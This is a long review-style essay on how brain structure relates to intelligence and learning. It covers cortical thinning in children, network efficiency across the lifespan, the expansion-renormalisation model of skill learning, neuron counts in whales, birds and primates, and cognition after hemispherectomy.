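But in 2014 Miguel Burgaleta and colleagues had reported results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. They tested and scanned 188 children and adolescents twice, two years apart. Those whose IQ rose showed no thinning on average, those whose IQ stayed the same showed moderate thinning, and those whose IQ fell a lot showed the most.

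Shaw and Schnack compared children who differed in IQ, while Burgaleta's team compared children whose IQ changed in different directions. A child with a high and stable IQ could have a fast-thinning cortex even if a sudden rise in IQ tends to go with slower thinning. Restlessness could also explain part of Burgaleta's result. Head movement makes the cortex look thinner on a scan, so a child who was tired or fidgety on the second visit might have both scored lower and appeared to have a thinner cortex. Whether a thicker or thinner cortex goes with higher ability depends on the child's age, so neither is a reliable sign of a more capable child.

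### The network from birth to age 90

Mousley and colleagues used diffusion MRI scans of 3,802 people aged 0 to 90 to study how the brain's wiring changes with age. Having more links is enough to shorten the paths in a network, so the team kept exactly 10% of the possible links in every brain's network. They then combined 11 network measures and found the main turning points in the overall direction of change at about ages 9, 32, 66 and 83.

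Global efficiency fell from birth to age nine (its correlation with age was -0.27), rose from nine to 32 (0.34), and declined slowly after that. The early fall is hard to reconcile with theories that explain intelligence by short paths through the whole brain, because children's thinking improves greatly in those nine years. Mousley and colleagues also cite a study in which children with more efficient networks had higher intelligence scores. The two findings are compatible, because efficiency may help explain why one child scores higher than another of the same age without explaining why nearly all nine-year-olds reason better than nearly all four-year-olds.

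Between ages nine and 32, integration and some kinds of specialisation rose together. Links among neighbouring regions became tighter (*r* = 0.19 for clustering) while paths across the whole brain became shorter. But the brain's large modules became less separate (*r* = -0.30), and modularity reached its lowest point at 31. Mousley and colleagues also write that small-worldness increased during this period, but their figures show a decrease (*r* = -0.47).

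Studies of brain activity have produced different results for the modules. *Evolution of brain network dynamics in neurodevelopment* cites evidence that they become more distinct from childhood to late adolescence while links between networks strengthen. *Brain Connectivity Analysis* describes early work in which correlations between nearby regions weakened with age and those between distant regions strengthened. Head movement produced some of this apparent shift. In 2012, several teams showed that small head movements strengthen short-range correlations in the data and weaken long-range ones, and young children move more than teenagers.

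Whether integration helps also depends on the network. In *Dissociable multi-scale patterns of development in personalized brain networks*, young people had better executive function if their movement network and default mode network were more separate from the rest of the brain. In networks that lie between these two extremes, more integration went with better performance. Networks for movement and the senses became more integrated with age, yet this integration went with worse executive function, so the changes that normally come with growing up don't always improve thinking.

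*Optimization of energy state transition trajectory supports the development of executive function* connects wiring to performance more directly. It modelled how much input each of 946 people aged 8 to 23 would need to activate the fronto-parietal system, given the physical connections in their own brain. The required "energy", a mathematical measure of this input rather than metabolic energy, declined with age. Lower requirements in the cingulate cortex went with better executive function and statistically accounted for part of its improvement with age. This supports integration during adolescence, although the study did not measure the inputs themselves.

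The turning point at 32 attracted the most attention because more measures changed direction there than at any other age. That age is approximate, since 32 appeared as a turning point in 97 of the 968 combinations of settings the team tried, compared with 241 for age nine. The study also compared different people at each age rather than following the same people over time. Executive function reaches adult levels more than ten years before 32, so the last decade of rising efficiency seems to add little to it.

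### Expansion and renormalisation

In adults, the leading account of practice combines recruitment with integration. Elisabeth Wenger and colleagues set out the expansion-renormalisation model in 2017. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The expansion, exploration, selection, and refinement (EESR) theory of plastic change* describes its current version, which has roughly five steps:

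1. A new task demands more than the existing circuits can deliver.
2. New synapses form in the relevant areas of cortex, and the tissue expands slightly.
3. Different circuits produce the movement on different attempts, so both performance and brain activity vary a lot.
4. Reward signals, carried partly by dopamine, strengthen the circuit that works best.
5. Surplus synapses disappear, activity falls and the tissue shrinks back, while repetition fine-tunes and insulates the connections that remain.

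In this model, the brain temporarily recruits extra synapses to find a better-integrated circuit. An earlier summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *The Brain Auditions Different Cells*, compares the process to a director auditioning actors and mentions the formation of new cells. But new neurons are unlikely in the cortex. *Changes in Gray Matter Induced by Learning* (Driemeyer, Boyke and colleagues, 2008) cites a study that dated cortical neurons by the carbon-14 from Cold War bomb tests and found evidence that the cortex makes neurons only during development.

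The main human evidence comes from *Repeated Structural Imaging Reveals Nonlinear Progression of Experience-Dependent Volume Changes* (Wenger, Kühn and colleagues). Fifteen right-handed men practised writing and drawing with their left hands for 30 to 45 minutes a day over seven weeks, and were each scanned up to 18 times. After four weeks, grey matter in the motor cortex on both sides had increased relative to 16 men who did not practise. Three weeks later the difference was no longer reliable, though the men were still practising and improving. Scans only at the start and end would have missed the change.

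The sample was small, and the comparison group had only three scans. But the men did their daily practice after visiting the scanner, so the increase was not an immediate effect of having just used the hand.

### A preregistered test

In *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses* (2023), Garzón, Helms and colleagues tested the model on a larger group and registered their predictions in advance. The senior author, Martin Lövdén, had helped develop the model. The team randomly assigned 70 adults in their twenties to practise at home or not, and 33 in the practice group and 30 in the control group completed enough scans for analysis.

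The task resembled playing short runs of piano chords. Each sequence had five chords, each played with one to four fingers of the left hand. The practice group trained on three sequences, five days a week for six weeks, usually for about 16 minutes at a time. Both groups had weekly scans in a 7-tesla machine, more than twice as strong as a standard 3-tesla research scanner. In the scanner everyone played at the same slow pace, so faster finger movements could not explain differences in brain activity.

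The practice group became faster on its trained sequences than the comparison group did, but on untrained sequences it improved no more than people who had only taken the weekly tests. The results supported the predictions about the brain less well.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Activity falls with practice | It fell in parietal and premotor cortex, but not in the primary areas for movement and touch |
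| Activity becomes more consistent from one attempt to the next | No detectable change |
| Grey matter expands, then partly shrinks back | No detectable change in thickness or volume |

Garzón and colleagues found a clear fall in activity when they compared trained with untrained sequences, but the difference between the training and comparison groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One reason may be that the comparison group also got some practice at the "trained" sequences by playing them every week during testing.

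The fall in activity may also mean that people's brains were doing less work. The areas involved help direct attention in space, and people who know a sequence by heart no longer need to read it carefully from the screen. If so, the fall is not evidence of efficiency, just as lower activity in intelligent people during an easy test is not.

The patterns for different trained sequences did not become easier to tell apart, as they should have if practice had made the same tissue carry more information. Trained sequences as a group did become more distinct from untrained ones. An earlier study that Garzón and colleagues cite found more distinct patterns for trained sequences when people played at full speed, so the slow pace in their own study may have hidden the effect.

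The lack of measured structural change is harder to attribute to noise, because repeated scans of the same person agreed well, with a median reliability of 0.78 for thickness and 0.92 for volume. But the team's simulations suggest that the scans would have detected only large changes, so some new synapses could have formed unnoticed.

Garzón and colleagues offer another explanation for why they found no increase in grey matter when earlier studies did. Most of those studies used a type of scan in which changes in blood vessels can look like changes in grey matter, while theirs largely cancels that effect. If this explanation is right, the earlier studies measured a real change, but what they reported as extra grey matter was partly blood.

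### Taxi drivers and jugglers

London's taxi trainees provide better evidence for lasting growth. They spend three or four years memorising about 25,000 streets to get a licence. In 2011 Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire published a study that followed 79 trainees and 31 other men. By the end, 39 trainees had qualified, and their grey matter had increased at the back of the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. It had not increased in the 20 trainees who failed or dropped out but returned for a second scan, or in the other men. All three groups had started with similar brains and memories.

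The trainees who qualified had studied about twice as many hours a week as those who did not, so the study cannot separate the effects of practice from those of success. The two groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. The growth did not make the qualified trainees better at memory in general. They were better at judging distances between London landmarks but worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory. That could mean the new knowledge is stored in tissue that had served other kinds of memory.

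The two results are compatible because Woollett and Maguire's taxi study covered years of learning, while Garzón and colleagues studied a different part of the brain over six weeks. But Woollett and Maguire scanned each person only twice, so they could not tell whether the hippocampus had been even larger halfway through.

The juggling studies cover weeks to months, and their results conflict. In 2004 a German team reported that 12 people who learned to juggle over three months gained grey matter in an area that processes visual motion, and lost some of it after they stopped. Driemeyer and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the experiment with 20 people and six scans. They found signs of an increase after only seven days. Grey matter in the area was higher during the five weeks of practice and decreased afterwards, although most participants could still juggle fluently.

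This looks like renormalisation, but the decline came after practice ended, so it could reflect disuse instead. The study also had no comparison group and did not correct for testing the whole brain. The increase was unrelated to how well people juggled or how long they practised.

*Gray matter volume is associated with rate of subsequent skill learning* (Sampaio-Baptista, Scholz and colleagues, 2014) used stricter statistics. Forty people juggled for 15 or 30 minutes a day, five days a week, for six weeks. Their juggling improved a lot, but scans before and after training showed no overall change in grey matter. In the four weeks after training, when nobody was supposed to juggle, the better performers gained more volume in parietal and motor areas than the others. The expansion-renormalisation model predicts the opposite, at least for that stage of learning.

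People who had more grey matter in certain visual and parietal areas at the first scan learned faster. Some of the differences between experts and novices in other studies could therefore have existed before the experts began to practise.

### Swelling or growth?

Some changes appear within hours. In *Rapid expansion and renormalization of parietal gray matter volume following associative learning*, Kleinschroth, Villa and colleagues combined three datasets covering 198 people. Grey matter volume had risen in parietal and other areas two hours after a memory task, and was back to normal by 12 hours. People who kept more of the increase in the left parietal cortex also remembered more.

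A newer kind of diffusion scan helps show what such changes consist of. In *Learning engages transient and sustained cellular mechanisms in the human brain*, Griffa, Palombo and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to separate the signals from cell bodies, cell branches and the surrounding fluid. In *Learning a new skill triggers both temporary cell swelling*, Dolan (2026) reports that 29 adults practised a five-key sequence for 15 to 20 minutes. Half an hour later, the cell-body signal had risen in four areas the task had used, and a day later it had returned to normal. The team attributes the rise to active cells taking in water.

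The signal from the branches, by contrast, rose in only two areas, the precuneus and the posterior parietal cortex, and was still raised after 24 hours. The increase was larger in people who improved more during the short breaks between practice blocks. New or enlarged connections would produce this pattern, though the scanner cannot detect them directly and the experiment had no comparison group of its own. The results suggest that an early increase in volume can be mostly water, while the change that matters for the skill is smaller and lasts longer.

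### Maps and synapses in animals

Animal experiments can test whether the extra tissue is necessary. In 2011 Amanda Reed and colleagues played tones to rats while stimulating the nucleus basalis, a structure deep in the brain that releases acetylcholine into the cortex. This enlarged the area of auditory cortex that responded to those tones, before the rats had learned anything about them. These rats then learned to tell similar tones apart more quickly than rats without the enlargement. Over the following weeks the enlarged area shrank back to normal, but the rats could still tell the tones apart just as well.

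Here recruitment by assignment sped up learning, but the skill did not depend on keeping the extra cortex. Reed's team proposed that a temporary surplus of neurons gives the brain more circuits to choose from.

Individual neurons follow a similar course in mice. *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning* (Kogan, Lu and Zuo, 2023) reviews an experiment in which mice learned to press a lever over two weeks. At first, more and more neurons in the motor cortex became active, in varied patterns. Later, a smaller group was active in a more repeatable pattern. Other mice quickly grew new dendritic spines as they learned to reach for food, and further training preserved many of them.

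With enough practice, the motor cortex may stop being necessary for a skill. Kogan and colleagues describe rats that had to press a lever twice with a particular delay between presses. Rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed beforehand could not learn the sequence, but rats that lost it after training could still perform, so other parts of the brain must have been enough by then. In such a case, a scanner would show the motor cortex becoming less active even if it had not become more efficient.

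However, expansion does not always reverse. In one human study that Kogan and colleagues cite, the area of motor cortex active during a finger sequence grew with practice and stayed large for weeks. In another study, rats trained on an obstacle course had more densely packed synapses once they had mastered it than while they were learning. Mediavilla, Özalay and colleagues, in *Learning-related contraction of gray matter in rodent sensorimotor cortex*, report that gray matter shrank with learning and associate this with new myelin. The model may describe some skills and brain areas well and others badly.

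In 2025, Marco Uytiepo and colleagues used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of the mouse hippocampus in three dimensions. They had labelled the neurons that were active when the mice learned to associate a place with a shock. These neurons had no more axon terminals or dendritic spines than their neighbours, but more of their terminals contacted several spines at once, so each neuron could reach more partners through the same number of terminals.

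This is close to pure integration, because the neurons gained connections without growing more of the parts that form connections. The terminals were no more likely to connect to neurons that had also been active during learning, which contradicts the common view that memories form by linking cells that fire together. The study covers one type of memory in one pathway, and because it captures a single moment, it cannot show whether the neurons had extra spines earlier and lost them.

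### Getting better at a task or becoming more intelligent?

None of the skills above requires a change in *g*. The finger training did not carry over to new sequences, and knowing London's streets does not help with a vocabulary test. Skills can transfer to very similar tasks. In *The learning-relative hemodynamic modulation of cortical plasticity* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2022), 12 people practised matching their grip to a target force for eight days, then did better than six untrained people when the target followed a new pattern. Both tasks still involve the same narrow ability, controlling a grip. By the time of that test, the trained group's brain activity had risen and returned to its starting level, while connectivity between regions persisted.

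Working-memory training is a more serious attempt to raise general ability, because working memory predicts intelligence well. Researchers hope that people who practise holding and updating information will also get better at reasoning. But people can improve at the exercise without enlarging their working memory. For example, someone might learn to group the items on a 3-back task into threes, which raises their score on that task but doesn't help with most other problems.

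Nęcka, Gruszka and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity*, gave 23 adults ten sessions of n-back training over two weeks and compared them with 23 who did not train. Both groups improved on a 2-back task in the scanner, but the trained group improved no more than the other. Training did not improve performance on a different task, which required people to stop a response they had already begun. It also had no detectable effect on the overall level of brain activity. But after training, accuracy became more closely related to activity in two parietal regions, so better performance may have required more engagement of these regions.

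The 2-back was deliberately easy, which left little room for the trained group to outperform the untrained group. The team also gave an intelligence test, but to check whether training reduced brain activity more in intelligent people, not whether it raised their intelligence. Studies that did test for gains in intelligence have had mixed results. Nęcka and colleagues cite an early experiment in which people who trained longer gained more on reasoning tests, but it was small and its comparison group did nothing in place of the training. One later meta-analysis found improvements in general ability after n-back training, while another found a noteworthy benefit only on other n-back tasks. The evidence for a broad gain is weak, and any gain is probably small.

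Schooling raises intelligence test scores. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data from more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education adds one to five IQ points. Some of that gain could come from specific skills that help on the tests, with no change in *g*. In 2025 Nicholas Judd and colleagues looked for lasting effects of an extra year of school on the brain. They compared UK Biobank members born just before and just after the cut-off for a 1972 reform that raised the British school-leaving age from 15 to 16. Among about 30,000 people scanned decades later, they found no effect on any structural measure, including cortical thickness, surface area and total brain volume.

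## Do species with more neurons think better?

Many species with more neurons do think better, at least when the extra neurons are in the cortex or in the pallium, its counterpart in birds. But the evidence covers few species and few abilities, and some biologists doubt that species can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Comparing species tells us about evolution, which has had millions of years to add neurons, but not about what one animal can do with the brain it has.

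### Why brain mass misleads

A young giraffe's brain weighs about 700 grams and a rhesus monkey's about 93 grams, yet each has about 1.7 billion neurons in its cortex, according to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025). The monkey's neurons are packed more densely. Hoofed mammals, like rodents, need far more extra cortex than primates do to hold additional neurons. By the paper's formula, a hoofed species with ten times as many cortical neurons as another has a cortex about 59 times as large.

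Adjusting for body size does not solve the problem. The encephalization quotient compares an animal's brain mass with the mass expected for its body. Mahon gives quotients of 2.4 to 4.8 for capuchin monkeys and 1.5 to 3 for gorillas and chimpanzees, although researchers often consider the apes more capable. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* cites studies in which absolute brain size predicted primates' test results much better than this quotient did. Those studies cannot separate brain size from neuron number, because larger primate brains also have more neurons. To separate the two, we have to count neurons in different orders of animals and compare them.

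### Counting neurons in dissolved tissue

In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator, a method for counting brain cells. Researchers weigh a piece of brain and grind it up in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. They shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, stain the DNA and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. They then use an antibody that binds to a protein in neurons to find what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

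Suppose a sample of 0.0001 millilitres contains 100 nuclei. Then 100 millilitres of the liquid contain 100 million, and if 5% of them carry the neuronal marker, the piece of brain had 5 million neurons. Grinding and shaking spread the nuclei evenly through the liquid, so it does not matter whether the neurons were unevenly spread in the intact brain.

Herculano-Houzel argues from such counts that the absolute number of neurons in the cortex or pallium is the best available predictor of a species' cognitive ability, and that neurons elsewhere matter less. Her group suspects, for example, that the elephant's huge number of cerebellar neurons help control its trunk.

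The table below combines the mammal figures listed by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues with neuron counts for birds. The parrot and songbird counts come from *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016). The counts for three members of the crow family come from *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* by Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022). The pilot whale figure comes from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* by Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), who used a different method.

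| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in cortex or pallium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
| Gorilla and orangutan | 574 g and 422 g | 8–9 billion (estimate) | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
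| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues |
| Long-finned pilot whale | – | 37 billion (disputed) | Mortensen and colleagues |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion | *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion | *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* |
| Carrion crow, hooded crow and rook | under 15 g | over 0.6 billion | Ströckens and colleagues |

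The pilot whale has far more cortical neurons than humans, who rank second in the table. Without the whale, the ranking looks plausible, since humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as any remaining species and the great apes come next.

### How many neurons does a whale have?

In 2007 Nina Eriksen and Bente Pakkenberg estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion neurons in its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. They counted cells in small frames on a sample of thin brain slices and scaled the result up to the whole volume, a method called stereology. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues instead dissolved the right half of one minke whale's brain, counted its neurons and doubled the result. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier figure and a little over a third of the estimate for gorillas and orangutans.

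They blame the older figure on too little sampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably fewer than one per frame. But random undersampling should make estimates unreliable, not consistently too high, and stereology has also given high counts for porpoises and pilot whales. Slices from unusually dense areas could not explain the gap either, because the older total implies an average of about 11,300 neurons per milligram of grey matter, while the densest block in the new study had only 4,510.

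The new count could in principle be too low. If the antibody had missed 9.6 billion neurons, the team would have counted them as other cells, raising the cortex's total of those cells by only about 8%, too little to stand out. However, the same antibody detected 54 billion neurons in the whale's cerebellum.

The low figure is more likely to be right, because it fits a prediction. Whales belong to the same branch of mammals as cattle and giraffes, and *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* had proposed in 2014 that they follow the same rule for neuron density. The rule for non-primates in general gives 3.4 billion neurons for a cortex of this size. The team studied only one animal, but individuals are unlikely to differ fourfold. Because the result bears on Herculano-Houzel's own hypothesis, an independent check would be valuable. A thorough stereological count of the left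 half of the brain, which still exists, would test both methods on the same animal.

The disagreement is even larger for pilot whales. Mortensen and colleagues concluded that the long-finned species has more neocortical neurons than any other mammal studied, including humans. The formula for hoofed mammals and whales gives about 3 billion for the closely related short-finned species, less than a tenth as many. If Mortensen's stereological count is right, neuron number is a poor guide to intelligence, since nothing suggests that pilot whales are smarter than people. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, had used the high whale counts as an argument against Herculano-Houzel, but withdrew that argument after the minke whale result.

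### Crows, parrots and ostriches

Birds show most clearly that animals with small brains can match animals with much larger ones on some cognitive tests. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. Researchers then replace the tube with a transparent one, and the animal has to go round to the end instead of pecking or grabbing at the food it can see. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that ravens and chimpanzees both succeeded every time, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times larger. Jackdaws did better than gorillas and bonobos, whose brains are 70 to 94 times larger. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, young ravens also matched chimpanzees and orangutans on most tasks in a broad set.

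Neuron counts partly explain how birds with small brains can match primates on a cognitive test. Parrot and songbird brains have on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. But a raven has only about a fifth as many pallial neurons as a chimpanzee has cortical neurons, so neuron number cannot explain why the two species score equally on the cylinder task. The task may be too easy to separate them, since neither ever fails.

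*Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that parrots had an average success rate of 45% on the same cylinder task, against 96% for crows and their close relatives, even though the two groups have similar neuron densities and often do equally well on other demanding tests. Either pallial neuron number does not predict self-control, or the task measures something else, such as how readily a bird explores with its beak.

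Ströckens and colleagues suggested that the location of neurons matters as well as their number. They compared the three crow species with pigeons, chickens and ostriches, using four birds of each. The ostrich was the critical case because it has the largest brain of any bird but no reputation for cleverness. Its pallium weighed more than three times as much as a crow's but had about 200 million neurons per hemisphere, compared with over 300 million in the crows. The difference from ostriches was statistically clear only for rooks.

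The difference was larger in the mesopallium and nidopallium, where the crows had twice as many neurons as the ostriches. These two areas mostly combine information instead of receiving it directly from the senses, so the result fits the idea that neurons in associative areas matter most. Recruitment would then mean assigning more neurons to these areas as well as having more neurons overall. However, all the clever birds in the study belong to one family, so any other trait that crows share could explain their abilities, and few researchers have tested ostriches' intelligence.

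Connections between neurons may also contribute to intelligence. *Bird brains* suggests that small, tightly packed neurons can exchange signals faster, which would give birds closer integration as well as more neurons. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* describes an enlarged relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum in parrots. Parrots also have 1.6 pallial neurons for every cerebellar neuron, while songbirds have about one and mammals 0.26.

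Fish that use tools are a more striking example of added wiring. Some wrasses carry shellfish to a rock and smash them open. In *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024) found that the telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the pallium, made up 24% of brain mass in three wrasse species and 15% in seven other fish. It did not contain a significantly larger share of the brain's cells in the wrasses. The extra mass came largely from thick bundles of fibres that connect the pallium with the inferior lobe, a structure that mammals and birds lack.

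This is evidence for integration, but it also fits recruitment. The team compared shares of cells, and wrasses also have many brain cells in total. A 12-gram fish of one tool-using species had about 117 million, more than a 177-gram trout. Cichlids also have the fibre bundles, but nobody has seen them use tools.

### Objections to the neuron count

The argument between Caspar's team and Herculano-Houzel began in 2023, when she estimated the number of forebrain neurons in *Tyrannosaurus rex* from fossil skulls and proposed that the dinosaur shared important mental abilities with monkeys and apes. Caspar and colleagues accept that neuron counts correlate with some abilities in living animals, but consider the relation too noisy for inferring how an extinct animal behaved.

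One objection is that larger animals have more neurons anyway. Body mass explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts across mammals, 90% among primates and 60% among birds. Some of the extra neurons may therefore handle sensation and movement in a larger body. But these percentages come from logarithmic scales spanning tiny to enormous animals, on which a twofold difference between two species is small. A gorilla weighs more than a person but has about half as many cortical neurons, so body mass cannot explain why humans have more.

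If neuron numbers matter, they should also have an effect within a species, but the evidence for this is mixed. Caspar and colleagues cite support from guppies bred for different brain sizes, but none from laboratory mice. They know of only one study across species that used actual neuron counts and accounted for the fact that closely related species are often similar. It covered more than a hundred bird species, according to the University of Barcelona (2022), and found that birds with more pallial neurons were more likely to invent new ways of feeding in the wild. This is good evidence, but only for one kind of ability in birds.

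Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They argue that thinking cannot be separated from how an animal senses and moves, so a test that seems to measure pure reasoning also measures eyes, hands or beaks. In one experiment they cite, three primate species watched a person perform sleight-of-hand tricks, and how well each species predicted the outcome depended on how its own thumbs work. In another, human babies who had failed a test of where an object was hidden could pass it when researchers put weights on their arms.

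They compare the search for the best brain measure to an argument over whether engine volume or the number of cylinders better describes how engines work. Either may predict acceleration, which we can measure directly, but they deny that we can measure intelligence directly. The lack of an agreed definition supports this view. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, mention a collection of at least 71 definitions of intelligence.

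These are strong reasons not to give each species a single score, but weaker reasons to ignore neuron number, which could still affect particular abilities, such as inventing new ways to feed. Also, not every ability depends on a particular kind of body. Gogola and colleagues describe similar circuits for working memory in crows and primates, whose brains evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years.

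Neurons may also differ in capability, which the count doesn't measure. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that a minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter, less branched dendrites and fewer spines than a giraffe's. If each whale neuron receives and combines less information, even the low count could overstate what the whale's cortex can do.

### Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

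Herculano-Houzel explains human intelligence by the number of cortical neurons, without assuming that the human brain has a special design. Primates pack their neurons densely and humans have the largest primate brain, so humans have the most cortical neurons. The frontal lobe seems to fit this account. Mahon reports that it is about as large as expected for an ape with a human-sized brain. Ströckens and colleagues cite a finding that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans, as it does in other primates. Humans have far more prefrontal neurons than other primates because they have more cortical neurons overall.

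However, the fit is loose. The formula used by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a primate brain of human mass, about 50% more than the 16.3 billion they list for humans. Humans therefore don't have more cortical neurons than the formula predicts, but a formula this imprecise could miss real changes in how the brain is built.

Different parts of the brain also grew by different amounts. According to figures that Barton and Barrett cite, the primary visual cortex is about twice as large in humans as in macaques, while later visual areas are about seven times as large. Those later areas also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers. In several lineages of apes, the cerebellum grew quickly relative to the neocortex.

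Human neurons also have more synapses. Mahon reports averages in the inferior temporal cortex of about 4,850 synapses per neuron in humans, 3,550 in gorillas, 2,885 in chimpanzees and 2,160 in macaques. Humans have about 1.7 times as many synapses per neuron as chimpanzees in this region. If that ratio holds across the whole cortex, where humans have about 2.5 times as many neurons, they have about four times as many synapses in total. Each human neuron would still connect to a smaller fraction of the others than a chimpanzee's does, which is the wiring problem that comes with any increase in brain size.

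The extra synapses may result from scaling. Across 25 primate species whose brain weights differed about 500-fold, the number of synapses per cubic millimetre varied less than twofold. Neurons are more spread out in larger brains, so each one has more synapses.

The clearest evidence of changed connectivity comes from comparing humans directly with chimpanzees. In 2019 Dirk Jan Ardesch and colleagues used diffusion MRI to map brain connections in 57 people and 20 chimpanzees. The connections they found only in humans mostly linked areas that combine several kinds of information, in the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes, and some belonged to pathways important for language. These connections contributed strongly to integration across the whole human brain network. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues had found that one of the language pathways, the arcuate fasciculus, reaches much further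 into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques.

This makes it unlikely that the human brain is just a scaled-up primate brain, because larger primate brains normally have sparser long-range connections. But tracing software can miss a thin pathway in a chimpanzee and find the same pathway in a person, so some connections that appear unique to humans may only be stronger in them. Neuron number and wiring also both changed after the two lineages split, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed to human abilities.

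Fossils show that hominin braincases grew over the past 3 million years from about 450 cubic centimetres to between 1,350 and 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals. Much of the early growth accompanied larger bodies, and brain size increased more independently of body size only in the last 500,000 years. Early members of our species, about 300,000 years ago, already had brains as large as ours, but longer and lower. The rounder modern shape became fully established only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, and Neanderthals never developed it.

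Brain shape therefore changed after brain size had largely stopped increasing. A rounder skull could reflect larger parietal areas or a larger cerebellum, but changes in the face and the base of the skull could also have affected its shape. Brains of similar volume may also have different numbers of neurons. Mahon describes a gene whose modern human variant increases neuron production in mouse embryos, while the Neanderthal variant does not.

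### Two small-brained relatives

Two extinct members of the human genus had brains about a third the size of ours. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. It stood about a metre tall and had a braincase of around 430 cubic centimetres. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa at the same time as the Neanderthals and had a braincase of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres.

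The primate formula gives estimates of about 8 billion cortical neurons for *Homo floresiensis* and 8 to 11 billion for *Homo naledi*. The formula overestimates the counts for both humans and chimpanzees, so the true numbers were probably lower, perhaps close to those of living great apes. If either species did things that no ape can do, something other than the number of neurons must have helped.

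Mahon credits *floresiensis* with sophisticated tools and perhaps seafaring. Archaeologists have found many stone tools in the cave where its bones were found, but disagree about how much skill they required. Many are simple flakes, and in 2006 Adam Brumm and colleagues showed that people on Flores had made similar ones more than 700,000 years ago. A bonobo named Kanzi learned to strike sharp flakes from stones after training, so basic toolmaking may not need much more than an ape's brain, although no wild ape is known to make and use cutting tools this way. The ancestors of *floresiensis* could have reached the island on rafts, or a storm or tsunami could have carried them there on floating vegetation. Archaeologists once attributed traces of fire in the cave to *floresiensis*, but later dating made modern humans the more likely source.

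The claims about *naledi* go further and are less secure. In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues argued that the species buried its dead deep in the Rising Star cave system and engraved the walls nearby. Berger also claimed that it used fire to light the way. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues replied the same year that the evidence established neither burial nor engraving. Bodies could have reached the chambers without burial, and nobody had dated the marks or shown that *naledi* made them. In 2024 Kimberly Foecke and colleagues reanalysed the chemistry of the sediment and found no sign that anyone had dug graves.

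In 2018 Ralph Holloway and colleagues reported that casts of the inside of *naledi* skulls showed frontal lobe folds more like those of other humans than those of apes. This suggests that some reorganisation did not depend on a large brain, but a cast shows only the brain's outer surface, not its connections or what the animal could do. The tools of *floresiensis* are therefore better evidence that a brain of this size could support skilled behaviour. They do not show that better wiring made up for missing neurons, because we do not know what else a larger-brained human could have done in the same place.

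## What happens when brain tissue is lost, reassigned or added?

Some people who lose half of their cortex in childhood grow up with normal verbal ability, but most end up with low intelligence scores. Animals with extra neurons or extra connections learn certain tasks better. Because the tissue changes in these cases, they can reveal causes that comparisons between people or species cannot. But the change in tissue may not be the only difference, since children who lose a hemisphere have usually been ill for years and a gene that adds neurons may have other effects.

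### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy that drugs cannot control. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues scanned six adults who had undergone this operation, called a hemispherectomy, between the ages of three months and 11 years (*Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, 2019). Their verbal scores ranged from 91 to 118 and averaged slightly above the population mean of 100. Their visual and spatial reasoning scores averaged 85, one standard deviation below the population mean.

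Each of these adults has roughly 8 billion cortical neurons, about as many as a gorilla, so the number of cortical neurons cannot by itself explain why people can talk and gorillas cannot. The six might still have scored higher with both hemispheres. The relation between brain volume and test scores is also too weak to predict a severe decline. At two IQ points per 100 cubic centimetres, the figure from Nave and colleagues' UK Biobank study, losing 600 cubic centimetres would lower IQ by about 12 points, although nobody knows whether the relation holds so far outside the normal range.

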